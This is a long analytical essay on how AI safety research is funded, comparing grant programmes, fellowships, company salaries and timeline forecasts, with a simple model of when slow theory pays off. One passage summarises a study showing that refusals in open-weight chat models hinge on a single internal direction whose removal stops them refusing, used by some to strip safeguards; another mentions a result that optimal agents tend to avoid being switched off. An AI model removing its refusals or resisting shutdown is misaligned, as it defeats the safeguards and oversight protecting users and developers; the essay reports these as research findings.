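The round did include theory. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* describes a project on software that reasons about its own successors. An AI system that rewrites itself would need to verify that the new version will act safely. If the new version acts only when it can prove an action safe, its safety depends on those proofs being correct. But Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent proof system of the relevant kind can't prove its own consistency, and an inconsistent system could "prove" that any action is safe. Researchers had found partial ways around this on paper, and the project was to turn them into working programs.

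FLI also funded a Swiss team that argued this approach was mistaken because such proofs rest on unrealistic assumptions about the world. The team proposed that a system should instead make small, reversible changes to itself and keep the ones that experience supported. With 37 small grants, FLI could fund both sides of a theoretical dispute, which a single large grant to either team would not have done.

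Some grants kept a small group going. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, reported funding of $49,310 from FLI and $8,700 from the Future of Humanity Institute, together enough for one part-time researcher until September 2016. Grace later led a widely cited survey of AI researchers on when machines would outperform people.

The largest effect of FLI's grant round may have been on people who never received a grant. Open Philanthropy thought the round had made safety research look more legitimate to academics, and it valued a workshop the programme supported at a major machine learning conference in 2016. Open Philanthropy couldn't tell how much of this would have happened without FLI.

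### The Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund typically pays an individual for six to twelve months. Between January 2022 and April 2023, half of its applicants had an answer within 29 days.

The Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2020* (2020) payout report lists ten grants and one made outside the normal cycle, worth up to $505,000 in total. Vanessa Kosoy received $100,000 to work on a mathematical theory of general AI and how to align it, based on learning theory, the study of what an algorithm can learn from data. Oliver Habryka, the fund manager who wrote up the grant, had not fully understood the research, so he relied on references from researchers at MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute and elsewhere. Nearly all of them thought the approach worth pursuing, and he was more excited about this grant than any other he wrote up in the round. A short-cycle funder can therefore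 support very abstract theory without fully understanding it, if people who do understand it vouch for the researcher.

Lee Sharkey received $44,668 in the same round to spend the year before his doctorate studying ways to monitor an AI system's internal processes while it runs. He later helped apply sparse autoencoders, the tool the DeepMind team came to doubt, to language models. His grant covered a literature review and early attempts, so it is hard to say how much it contributed to that work.

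*May 2021* (2021), a report by the Long-Term Future Fund, covers 27 grants worth $1.65 million. John Wentworth received $35,000 to test the "natural abstraction hypothesis", which holds that very different minds tend to settle on the same high-level concepts. For example, almost any mind predicting how a distant gas will behave would track its temperature and pressure rather than the position of every molecule. If the hypothesis is true, an AI system may already use many of the concepts people care about, which would make it easier for people to tell the system what they want. Four of the fund's six managers gave the application the highest possible score.

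Another manager, Adam Gleave, was wary of supporting independent researchers for long because he thought few people work well alone. He made an exception for Adam Shimi, who received $60,000 for a year. Shimi already had a doctorate, wanted to join an organisation eventually and spent about an hour a week with a mentor at MIRI. Supporters of longer grants have proposed mentoring much like this.

The fund's largest grant in each of these two rounds was for a doctorate, a much longer project. In 2020 it promised Richard Ngo up to $150,000 for a three-year doctorate, and in 2021 it gave Amon Elders $250,000. Both had missed or been ineligible for the usual university funding. Gleave was generally hesitant about doctoral grants, because good students can usually find money elsewhere and the fund would mostly hear from students other funders had rejected.

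Small grants could also make existing long-term support more useful. One doctoral student at Oxford lived on £15,000 a year and received a second grant for things like office equipment and a cleaner. Gleave estimated that an extra $20,000 a year would buy such a student two to eight more working hours a week, at $50 to $200 an hour. He would gladly pay $50 an hour but was doubtful about $200.

### Sempere's retrospective

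The best-known attempt to check the fund's results is *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021). Sempere looked at grants from the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, so recipients had had at least two years to produce something. He searched for each recipient on Google and on two online forums where AI safety researchers publish, then compared what he found with the grant's goals.

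| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 (26%) | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 (22%) | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 (13%) | $80,000 |
| Unsuccessful | 3 (13%) | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 (26%) | $287,900 |

By this count, 11 of the 23 grants (48%) met or beat expectations, and they received 41% of the money. Sempere himself wrote of a success rate of 30% to 40%, which he found a little disappointing but thought might be about right for a fund that takes risks.

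The success rate would rise to 74% if all six grants with little information had succeeded. Sempere first assumed that a lack of information meant failure, but when he followed up on some of the grants, he found work that was unpublished or hard to locate. Theoretical work is particularly easy to miss.

Success also meant different things for different grants. One of the two evaluations he published covered Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment and whose average views rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. The other covered a community centre in Moscow that had survived and become financially independent. Neither provides much evidence on whether short grants produce good research.

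Sempere had ties to the fund he reviewed. He was living on a $41,337 grant from it for a year of independent research, and Ozzie Gooen, who suggested the review, had just served as a guest manager there. Sempere left out five grants because of perceived conflicts of interest. Even so, his review is more critical than most funders' accounts of themselves.

He also noticed that people who had already done the kind of work they proposed did much better than those who hadn't. If grants follow this pattern, researchers explore an idea unpaid and receive a grant once they have shown they can do the work. The fund then looks good at choosing grantees partly because someone else, often the researcher, has already funded the riskiest stage.

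### MATS and OpenAI's short programmes

MATS is a ten-week programme that pairs each newcomer with an experienced researcher. In one of its best-known papers, from the early 2024 cohort, Andy Arditi and colleagues found that in many open-weight chat models, refusing a harmful request depends on a single direction in the model's internal activity. When they removed that direction, the models stopped refusing. The result was easy to check, and other people quickly used it, including some who wanted to strip the safeguards from open models.

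This problem was close to ideal for a short programme because the models were free to download, the test took little computing time, and a mentor could tell within weeks whether the idea was working.

MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni now work in AI safety, but this figure has no comparison group. MATS rejects most applicants, and those it accepts were already interested enough to apply. If 60% of the applicants who narrowly missed a place also ended up in the field, the programme would have changed the career paths of about one participant in five. MATS could estimate this effect by tracking those applicants, and could also compare their research with that of its alumni.

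OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants, announced in December 2023, offered $10 million for research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Laboratories, nonprofits and individuals could apply for grants of $100,000 to $2 million, and graduate students for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000. OpenAI promised decisions within about four weeks of the deadline.

Five months after the announcement, OpenAI disbanded the team that ran the grants. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that it never received the 20% of computing power the company had publicly promised. The new grantees lost the people who had chosen them and would likely have judged any renewal. There seems to be no public evaluation of the grants as a group, so their results have to be traced through individual recipients' papers.

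OpenAI has since started another short programme. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* describes a scheme that runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027 and provides a stipend, computing resources and mentors. Each fellow is expected to finish a paper, benchmark or dataset by the end. Applicants could wait 12 weeks after the deadline for an answer, which is more than half the length of the fellowship. Someone who needed a second fellowship to follow the first would have to apply for it early in the first.

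### The large calls of 2025

Open Philanthropy's $40 million call in 2025 was more flexible than most. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million, and projects would usually last between six months and two years. Applicants first had to submit only 300 words. Open Philanthropy promised to reply within two weeks and aimed to decide within about two months of receiving a full proposal. It would also consider giving general support to existing organisations and funding new ones.

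Theorists could apply, but projects had to study large language models or offer insights that could plausibly carry over to them. A proposal like FairBot would have had to argue that it was relevant to language models, unlike a proposal to study backdoors. A two-year project that started in mid-2025 will end in mid-2027, so most of the call's results are still to come.

The UK's Alignment Project is further along. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and chose 60, about one in 13 applications. The £27 million available averages £450,000 per project, more than twice the average FLI grant.

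UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains that the recommended length of four to six months applied to projects AISI paid for directly, while the recommendation for the programme in general was six to 24 months. Even that is short for a university that has to hire someone. Applicants pointed out that they could not recruit a postdoctoral researcher by AISI's preferred start date, about two weeks after the paperwork. AISI replied that applicants could include hiring time in their project plans. It would pay doctoral students for their work on a project, but would not fund a full four-year doctorate.

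The programme relies heavily on deliverables. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* gave applicants 500 words to explain the problem and how they would solve it, and another 500 for their deliverables and timeline. One of the five selection criteria was whether the research would have "clear, tangible outputs". Grantees typically have a monthly call with an AISI researcher and are paid monthly, after reporting on their milestones. At the end, AISI checks whether they have produced what they agreed to. If a project can't be completed, then unless there are good reasons, the funders may stop paying or ask for some of the money back.

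The programme funded quite a lot of theory, even though these terms seem unfavourable to it. AISI told applicants that it had no preference between theoretical and experimental work, and *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* says that it deliberately chose areas it thought the safety community underrated. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes a project by Benjamin Van Roy to build a general mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the economics of incentives and information to the control of AI systems. One of their questions is whether designers could shape a system's behaviour by choosing what it remembers and forgets, a choice employers don't have with human staff.

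Theorists can work to milestones if they promise a paper rather than a particular theorem. It also helps that Van Roy, Bergemann and Morris are professors at leading universities, who will still have their jobs if their projects fail. The Alignment Project gave short grants to people whose posts already offered more security than a long grant would, so we will learn little from its record about how a theorist without a post would fare on the same terms.

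Results are starting to appear. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, which acknowledges money from the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving, came out in September 2026, at most ten months after AISI had planned to announce its decisions. It examines an extra stage of training before the usual safety training, in which developers try to instil good behaviour. Its references include posts by OpenAI and Anthropic from March and May 2026. The deadline for first applications was in September 2025, so milestones didn't stop the researchers from responding to work they couldn't have planned for. They also used AI to help generate ideas and run experiments. As AI gets better at this, a six-month experimental grant should buy more than it used to.

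It is less clear what happens to the other projects when the money runs out. In early 2026, UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* said AISI expected to reopen applications that summer. By August, AISI had dropped that plan, though it expected to offer other academic grants. Grantees who had planned around a second round had to look for funding elsewhere.

### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

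Milestone programmes can run for several years. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), loosely modelled on the American ARPA, started one called Safeguarded AI in 2024 with a budget of £59 million. The programme's director, David Dalrymple, wanted AI systems whose plans come with a mathematical guarantee. People would describe the relevant part of the world in a formal model and state which outcomes are unacceptable. An AI system would then propose a plan, along with a proof that the risk within that model stays below an agreed limit. A simpler program could check the proof, so people wouldn't have to trust the system that wrote it.

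ARIA divided the work into mathematical tools for writing such models, machine learning to produce the plans and proofs, and trials in areas such as energy networks. In late 2025 it scaled back its plans for the machine learning because general-purpose models were improving faster than expected, and put more emphasis on the mathematical tools. The programme could change direction as much as a long grant allows, but its leaders made the choice. A team whose part no longer fits has less protection than it would under general support.

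### Results that took several grants

The table compares the programmes. A dash means that there is no reliable figure.

| Programme | Money | Awards | Usual length | Who has judged the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLI, 2015 | $6.5M–$7M | 37 | Up to three years, paid yearly | Open Philanthropy, a co-funder |
| Long-Term Future Fund, two rounds in 2018–2019 | $803,650 in the grants reviewed | 23 reviewed | Often six to twelve months | Sempere, a later grantee |
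| MATS | — | — | Ten weeks, with extensions | MATS |
| OpenAI, Superalignment Fast Grants | $10M | — | One year for student fellowships | — |
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 | About $40M planned | — | Six months to two years per project | Too early |
| Alignment Project | £27M | 60 | Four to 24 months | Too early |
| ARIA, Safeguarded AI | £59M | — | Several years, with milestones | Too early |

Short programmes have been good at bringing people into the field, spreading money across rival ideas, and producing experiments that others can check within months. They rarely pay for several years of one person's thinking unless that person already has a university place. Other slow or expensive work suffers too. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics about studies that collect data from people, such as experiments on whether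 a chatbot manipulates its users. The researchers agreed that such studies were valuable, and the main obstacles they reported were a lack of time, money and access to participants. The survey didn't cover grant length, but a six-month project is too short to recruit several hundred people and follow them for a year.

Some of the best theoretical work by the Long-Term Future Fund's grantees took more than one grant. Alexander Turner received $30,000 from the fund in 2019, as a doctoral student, and another $30,000 in 2021. Over that period, he and his colleagues proved a version of a claim that Bostrom had made informally in *Superintelligence*. They showed that in a broad class of simplified environments, the best strategy for most goals keeps many options open, which usually includes not being switched off. In addition to the grants, Turner had several years of security from his university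 place.

Similarly, Kosoy was already developing infra-Bayesianism with MIRI's support when the fund's $100,000 arrived, so the theory depended on at least two funders. Timaeus began with money for a six-month project and secured long-term funding only after several further steps.

A series of short grants can therefore support slow research, but only if every renewal is approved. A researcher with an 80% chance of renewal each year has a 41% chance of reaching a fifth year. The cases people remember are those in which every renewal was approved. Funding may also be interrupted for reasons unrelated to the research. In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund put on hold roughly the lowest-rated 40% of the grants it wanted to make because it was unsure of its own income.

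## Careers: fellowships, job security and company salaries

When a grant renewal fails or comes late, the field can lose a researcher as well as a project, because people who run out of money take other jobs. How serious this is depends on how easily they can find another safety job and how much AI companies will pay them.

### From a fellowship to a first post

Most researchers now enter the field through a fellowship lasting a few months. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) describes one that ran from January to April, in which each fellow did a supervised project on AI governance. The Pivotal fellowship in London lasts two months. According to Harvard career services' *Pivotal Research AI Safety Research Fellow*, 70% of the fellows in one cohort who applied for an extension got up to six more months. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of hiring in the field,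 forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish such programmes this year, although many accept fewer than 3% of applicants.

Some fellows then need a grant to live on until they find a job. BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants* offers $20,000 to $200,000 and has made 84 awards worth $5.3 million, an average of about $63,000. Recipients work full time, send weekly updates on their milestones, and return any unspent money if they get a job.

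The terms in Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* are looser. Bryce Cai received three to six months of funding and planned to study topics such as interpretability. Although short, the grant left him free to switch to an internship at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, which then hired him. Coefficient chose his case as an example of success, and none of the four recipients it profiles went into theoretical alignment research.

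People give up at several points along this path, and many never get even one place. *Stop Applying And Get To Work*, a personal account of changing career, describes about seven months spent mainly on applications and advises people in the same position to start doing useful work without waiting for approval. That advice is only for people with enough savings.

Some fellows find no job after their fellowship. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay examined 647 profiles of current and former fellows from nine programmes and found that 11% had gone on to another fellowship. About 80% of alumni seemed to be working in AI safety, mostly at non-profits, and MATS reports a similar share for its own alumni. But Clay estimated this quickly by eye, and the data covered only people who listed their fellowship on LinkedIn. People who have left the field have less reason to list it, so the true share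 may be lower.

Employers say they lack senior staff to supervise new hires. John Teichman conducted interviews for MATS in late 2025 with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. He reports in *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital* that organisations therefore hire people who need little supervision, and rely heavily on references from researchers they trust. Some employers found three-month projects too short to show whether a researcher can work independently or does well only under close supervision.

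Young theorists are also at a disadvantage because technical employers mostly want people who can run experiments quickly within an existing line of research. Most of the people Teichman interviewed expected this to change within two years, as AI does more of the experimental work and people who open up new lines of research become more valuable. Until then, theorists training for those jobs need some way to support themselves.

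### The dispute over one-year grants

In the online debate about young researchers, Open Philanthropy staff defended their short, one-off transition grants by saying that recipients knew the terms and that most could probably find a paid post in less than a year. A critic replied that changing career usually takes longer, and that few organisations then had the money to hire people for good work. The critic advised anyone who couldn't negotiate a longer grant not to leave a secure job until they had found a second funder to cover another year or two.

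A second funder helps only if its money starts when the first grant ends. Under Coefficient's current terms, recipients must report any other income during the grant, and Coefficient may then change the grant's amount or length. Other Coefficient programmes offer longer support. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Open call*, Coefficient's field-building programme frequently gives multi-year support, with grants averaging around $300,000.

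The critic also warned that a second year of funding could depend on unstated conditions. In the critic's view, Open Philanthropy avoided work that might embarrass it or Dustin Moskovitz, or annoy political allies. The critic's examples included right-of-centre policy groups and research on whether AI systems have moral value. The critic said researchers would never hear this directly and would just find that their funding had stopped. The critic was confident about the general pattern but called the account of the funder's motives speculative.

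Open Philanthropy staff member lukeprog explained the shortage of right-of-centre grants differently, saying that millions of dollars were available for right-of-centre groups working on catastrophic risks from AI, but that years of searching had turned up only a few that seemed good enough. Both accounts could be partly right, because Open Philanthropy advised several donors and the critic was mainly describing the largest, Good Ventures. Good Ventures later said it had become open to funding research on AI's moral status and a wider range of right-of-centre policy work, which implies that it had been turning some of this down.

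The critic also said that MIRI could not get Open Philanthropy's money and guessed that Redwood Research couldn't either, though someone at Redwood disputed this. Moskovitz has since given MIRI $10 million, and Coefficient has given Redwood a two-year grant. If the critic meant that these groups were permanently shut out, the critic was wrong. But when a funder's preferences change this much, anyone on a one-year grant risks losing their income at renewal even if their work hasn't gotten worse.

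### What late renewals do to research staff

People can lose their jobs even when a grant is renewed, if the money arrives late. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) used tax records to follow staff in American university laboratories. Among laboratories whose R01 grants the NIH renewed, it compared those whose new money came more than 30 days late with those whose money came on time. More than a fifth of the renewals were late.

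When a laboratory's only R01 grant was renewed late, its staff became three percentage points more likely to have no job in the United States, an increase of almost 40%. For graduate students and postdocs, the increase was 6.1 points. About half of those who no longer had American jobs seem to have left the country, and most published less afterwards. Those who stayed in American jobs earned 20% less than colleagues whose funding had not lapsed. Gaps of more than 90 days were no more harmful than shorter ones.

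Funding delays did not affect the jobs of professors, or of staff in laboratories with more than one R01. An earlier paper, *Science, interrupted* (Tham, 2023), helps to explain why. From three months before a delay to a year after it, the affected laboratories cut their spending by half, and by more than 90% in the worst month, mostly by paying less to staff. Laboratories with a second grant could keep paying people while they waited for the delayed one.

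An independent AI safety researcher with one grant is in a similar position to a postdoc in a single-grant laboratory, but without a university's support. Someone on one-year grants needs four renewals to work for five years. If one renewal in five comes late, as at the NIH, they have a 59% chance (1 − 0.8⁴) of at least one gap, even if the funder approves every renewal. A five-year grant would avoid this risk, but so would deciding on renewals several months early.

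The effect may be larger or smaller in AI safety. Researchers who can easily get well-paid industry jobs may leave sooner when their funding ends, though some of those jobs would still be in AI safety.

### What happens to research after tenure

University tenure offers far more security than any grant. In *Tenure and Research Trajectories*, Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues (2024) followed 12,611 American faculty members who received tenure between 2012 and 2015, from five years before tenure to five years after. Their publication rate rose steeply and usually peaked in the year before tenure. It then stayed high in laboratory fields such as biology and chemistry, but fell in mathematics, economics, business, sociology and political science. Hardly anyone stopped publishing altogether.

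Novel papers also became more common after tenure, while papers in the most-cited 5% for their subfield and year became rarer. Tripodi and colleagues called a paper novel if it cited combinations of journals that rarely appear together. About two-thirds of faculty took up at least one new topic after tenure, and nearly all of them also continued with an old one. Post-tenure papers on new topics were more likely to be highly cited than those on old topics, perhaps because the old topics had fewer good questions left.

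Mathematics is the field in the study most like alignment theory. Mathematicians tend to work alone or in small groups, and they don't run laboratories where students and postdocs keep producing papers if the professor slows down. In Physics World's *Tenured scientists in the US slow down and produce less impactful work*, Tripodi suggested that teams and steady funding may keep output high in laboratory fields. A theorist on a long grant would have no team or laboratory to maintain. Experimental safety research is more like computer science, where output held up.

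Supporters of short grants see the fall in mathematics as a warning about what people do when nobody is checking. It could also mean that mathematicians had moved to harder problems. Someone who spends five years on one difficult theorem counts as having slowed down, and a novelty measure based on citing unusual combinations of journals might not reflect the theorem's importance.

The study can't show that tenure caused any of these changes. Universities promote people after a run of good years, which is sometimes partly luck, so highly cited papers would tend to become rarer afterwards even if tenure had no effect. Tripodi and colleagues found no such break among people from similar doctoral programmes who went to Europe, joined government laboratories or had not received tenure. But nobody had selected those people at a high point in their careers, so the comparison doesn't rule out luck.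 Novelty rose gradually, with no clear jump at tenure, and may simply increase with experience.

Tenure is also not much like a three-year grant, since it has no end date. The years before tenure are the closer comparison, because a young professor has a job for several years and then faces one decisive review. Faculty tended to produce their most-cited paper in those years and their most novel one later. A funder that wants bold theory might therefore have to accept fewer widely cited papers. Myers and Tham's survey of professors suggested that a long grant may not be enough to make people bold if they still fear a later review.

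### Doctoral fellowships

A doctorate offers the longest support that most newcomers can hope for. The Vitalik Buterin fellowship, described in the Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *Technical PhD Fellowships*, pays tuition for five years and $40,000 a year for living costs at universities in the United States, Britain and Canada. This is close to a long grant that doesn't demand quick results, though students still have to meet their universities' requirements. FLI took no applications in autumn 2026 while it reconsidered the programme, and has not said when applications will reopen.

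The Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on how AI systems with different goals can cooperate, has reduced its PhD fellowship funding. The first round covered tuition and up to $40,000 a year in living costs. The next round did not cover tuition and reserved the living stipend for a few exceptional candidates, according to the listing *PhD Fellowship, Cooperative AI (2026)*. The foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* says the fellows ranked in the top 1% of applicants.

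The Cooperative AI Foundation has also dropped the living stipend for 2027. Its *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027* offers $7,000 a year for conferences and computing, $600 for wellbeing and productivity, and small equipment grants. One of the old $40,000 stipends would pay for about five of these packages. The money can therefore reach more students, but it helps only those whose living costs are already covered.

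Funders outside AI safety still offer full support, but with different conditions. AI Singapore's *AISG PhD Fellowship Programme* funds students for up to four years and expects them to publish at leading venues. Grainger College of Engineering's *Apple Scholars in AI/ML PhD Fellowship 2026* describes a company fellowship for students nominated by their universities.

| Fellowship | Living costs | Tuition | Length |
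|---|---|---|---|
| Buterin (paused) | $40,000 a year | Yes | Five years |
| Cooperative AI, first round | Up to $40,000 a year | Yes | Up to three years |
| Cooperative AI, 2026 | Up to $40,000 a year for a few | No | Up to three years |
| Cooperative AI, 2027 | None | No | One year, can be extended |
| AI Singapore | Up to S$6,700 a month | Yes | Up to four years |
| Apple | Up to $40,000 a year | Yes | Two years |

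Students who can't get one of these usually depend on their university or supervisor for funding, and may have to teach or work on something else in return. Coefficient's transition programme pays for graduate study and will consider students whose existing funding restricts their research in this way. BlueDot generally doesn't fund doctorates, because it thinks they are rarely the most direct route to useful safety work.

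### What companies offer

A researcher at an AI company has no grant to renew and usually earns much more than a grantee. FLI believes that joining a company that is racing to build AI at or above human level without pushing for strong regulation does more harm than good, even on a safety team. Buterin fellows must therefore agree to donate half of their gross pay, including shares, if they join such a company within two years of finishing the fellowship. FLI names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI as such companies.

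If the company paid $400,000 a year, a former fellow who kept this promise would still have $200,000 before tax. That is five times the fellowship's stipend and twice a $100,000 grant.

Companies can also offer access that no grant will buy. According to Teichman's report, only people inside the leading companies can study how to build safety methods into a commercial model, which means reducing harmful answers without making the model less accurate or worse at coding. Outsiders would also have struggled to run the Claude Sonnet 4.5 experiment, because Anthropic had not yet released the model.

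Company teams have produced much of the field's influential experimental work, including reinforcement learning from human feedback and a good deal of the research on sparse autoencoders, but less of the theory. Logical induction, the off-switch game and ELK all came from non-profits or universities, although Paul Christiano had worked at OpenAI before he founded ARC, which produced ELK. These are only the best-known results, and companies' share might be larger in a full count.

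A company salary gives researchers more security than it gives their projects. Neel Nanda's team kept their salaries when they dropped their main project, but OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team and ended the programme. A company can also decide which questions its staff study, and can withhold results that would help competitors or damage its reputation. Non-profits sometimes restrict publication too, as MIRI did, but they have less commercial reason to.

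Some people who join companies stop working on safety. Clay estimated that about 30 of the 647 fellows (4.5%) worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. The critic of Open Philanthropy's transition grants thought insecure funding made this worse, because people under financial pressure predictably end up at the companies building the most powerful AI.

### Whether patient grants can compete

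For experimental researchers, a long grant competes poorly with a company job unless it comes with computing power and access to the newest models. Theorists need less of both, so a funder has a better chance of attracting them, but lower pay is still an obstacle. Someone who turns down $400,000 a year for a $100,000 grant gives up $1.5 million over five years, however secure the grant is. Some people will accept the grant because they badly want to work on their own ideas and others because no company would hire them, and a funder may find it hard to tell the two apart.

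Funders could afford to pay a small number of theorists more. Paying fifty people $250,000 a year would cost $12.5 million annually, a little over 1% of what Coefficient expects to give in 2026. These salaries would narrow the pay gap with companies but not close it, and they would make it more tempting to relabel existing work as safety research.

A funder could also make short grants less risky by guaranteeing a final payment. Late renewals didn't harm the NIH staff whose laboratories had a second grant, and a guaranteed payment could protect researchers in a similar way. If a funder promised six months' pay to anyone whose $100,000 one-year grant it didn't renew, each payment would cost $50,000. If it renewed four grants out of five, the promise would cost an average of $10,000 per grant. The funder would have to put the promise in the grant agreement so that researchers could rely on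 it.

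## Whether there is time for research that pays off late

Slow research is worth funding only if its results still matter when they arrive. If AI can do most human work by 2028, a theory finished in 2031 may come too late. By then AI systems might do such research better than people, or companies might already have built the systems the theory was meant to make safe. People who expect AI to advance this quickly often conclude that funders should pay only for work that is useful within months.

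### Forecasts in late 2026

The most urgent version of this argument comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed AI development. Once it arrived, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. The update also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

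Their main evidence was an estimate by the testing organisation METR that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up this large by November was less than 4% even under the group's most aggressive model.

Other forecasters expect far more time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May in which the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If that happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The survey counted AI as AGI only if it outperformed nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. AI could make most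 alignment researchers redundant well before it met that standard.

The survey also came before AI's largest successes in mathematics, and recent forecasts have mostly predicted slower progress than occurred. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of predictions with events. Todd, more optimistic than most, had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. AI reached 94% by September. But most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on economic growth and employment so far, so an error about a test doesn't imply an equal error about the economy.

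Forecasts also change faster than grants. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and his co-authors had moved their date for autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the November forecast was even more urgent. A funder that changed its grant terms with each update would have reversed itself within a year.

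### Funding for the futures where it matters most

Supporters of slow research reply that a funder should consider how much its money can achieve in each possible future, as well as how likely that future is. A theory grant made today achieves little if AI takes over research next year but could achieve a great deal if 15 years remain, so a funder might choose its theory grants with the longer future in mind. Kidd's hedge rests partly on this reasoning.

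Whether to fund research that pays off late depends on what else the money could do. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 70% chance that safety researchers have three more years and a 30% chance that they have 15. A million dollars of quick work is worth one unit in either case. A million dollars of slow theory is worth nothing in the short future and four units in the long one. Theory then has an expected value of 1.2 units, compared with 1.0 for quick work. But if quick work is worth two units in the short future, because the danger is greater and fewer people are prepared, its expected value rises to 1.7.

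Policy could also allow more time for research. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and they want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If a pause came, someone would need to have research ready that could benefit from the extra years. A funder that had stopped supporting slow research entirely would have to spend part of the pause recruiting and training theorists again.

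### The worked example with an uncertain horizon

The earlier invented example, in which a researcher chose between a known approach and a new one, assumed that every success was worth the same whenever it came. Now suppose that after each year there is a fixed chance, h, that further research stops mattering. The new approach still costs 0.2 expected successes in the first year and gains 0.12 in each later year, but each later year counts only if research still matters by then. If funding never runs out, the overall gain from trying the new approach is

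−0.2 + 0.12 × [(1 − h) + (1 − h)² + (1 − h)³ + …] = −0.2 + 0.12 × (1 − h)/h

This is positive if (1 − h)/h is greater than 0.2/0.12, or 5/3, so h must be below 3/8. The new approach is worth trying only if the chance that research stops mattering is below 37.5% a year. At 37.5%, the researcher can expect 1/0.375, or about 2.7, useful years, including the first.

Most grants do end, and that lowers the threshold. With a three-year grant, only two later years can make up for the first.

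| Guaranteed funding | Highest yearly chance at which the new approach is worth trying |
|---|---|
| Three years | 12% |
| Five years | 32% |
| Ten years | 37% |
| No end date | 37.5% |

Short timelines don't automatically favour short grants. If research has a 20% chance of ceasing to matter each year, a researcher should try the new approach with five guaranteed years of funding, but not with three. Guaranteeing more than five years adds little, because the research is unlikely to still matter by then.

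The two sets of forecasts fall on opposite sides of these thresholds. A 35% to 65% chance of full white-collar automation between mid-November 2026 and the end of 2027 equals about 31% to 60% a year. If research stops mattering when that happens, a three-year grant is far too short to make the new approach worthwhile, and even unlimited funding would do so only near the bottom of that range. The survey's median answers imply roughly 2% a year, which is low enough to make the new approach worthwhile in every row of the table.

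A researcher unsure which forecasters are right can weigh each forecast by how likely it is to be correct. Over five guaranteed years, trying the new approach lowers the expected number of successes by about 0.09 if the yearly chance is 50% and raises it by about 0.26 if the yearly chance is 2%. The researcher should therefore try it if the slower forecast, 2%, has at least a one-in-four chance of being right. With only three guaranteed years, that forecast would have to be at least 77% likely.

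These results depend heavily on how soon the researcher can tell whether the new approach works. If that takes two years instead of one, with 0.3 expected successes a year in the meantime, the threshold under unlimited funding falls from 37.5% to 21%, and if it takes three years, to 15%. This is bad news for theorists who can't tell good work from bad for several years, and it gives a funder a reason to pay for anything that would help them find out sooner.

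The starting odds matter just as much. The threshold would be 21% if the new approach had a 0.2 chance of success in its first year, and 62% if it had a 0.4 chance. A funder that finds better ideas can therefore justify backing them even if timelines are much shorter.

The calculation also assumes that findings lose all their value when human research stops mattering. That would be true after a catastrophe, but if AI systems take over the research, they could start from what people had found. The researcher has a 0.3 chance of finding a proven new approach in the first year. If passing it on to AI systems adds more than two-thirds of the value of a success, this alone makes up for the initial loss of 0.2, and the new approach would be worth trying however soon AI took over. Theorists would first need to write down unfinished ideas in a form that AI systems could use, which MIRI did not do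 for outsiders with its private research.

### Models of when to spend

A funder with savings has to decide how quickly to spend them as well as how long its grants should last. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder that controls all the money for reducing AI risk. Each year the funder can pay for safety research, pay for influence over AI developers, or invest the money and spend it later. In the model, the chance that AGI goes well rises along an S-shaped curve as research and influence accumulate, so extra work helps most in the middle of the curve.

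In its simplest form, with research as the only use of money, the model has two equations:

M′ = rM − x and R′ = x^η

M is the funder's money, r is the return on investment, x is yearly spending and R is the stock of research. M′ and R′ are the rates at which money and research grow. The exponent η measures how quickly extra spending loses its effect. Cook guessed that η is 0.3 for research, which means that doubling a year's spending would produce only 23% more research that year.

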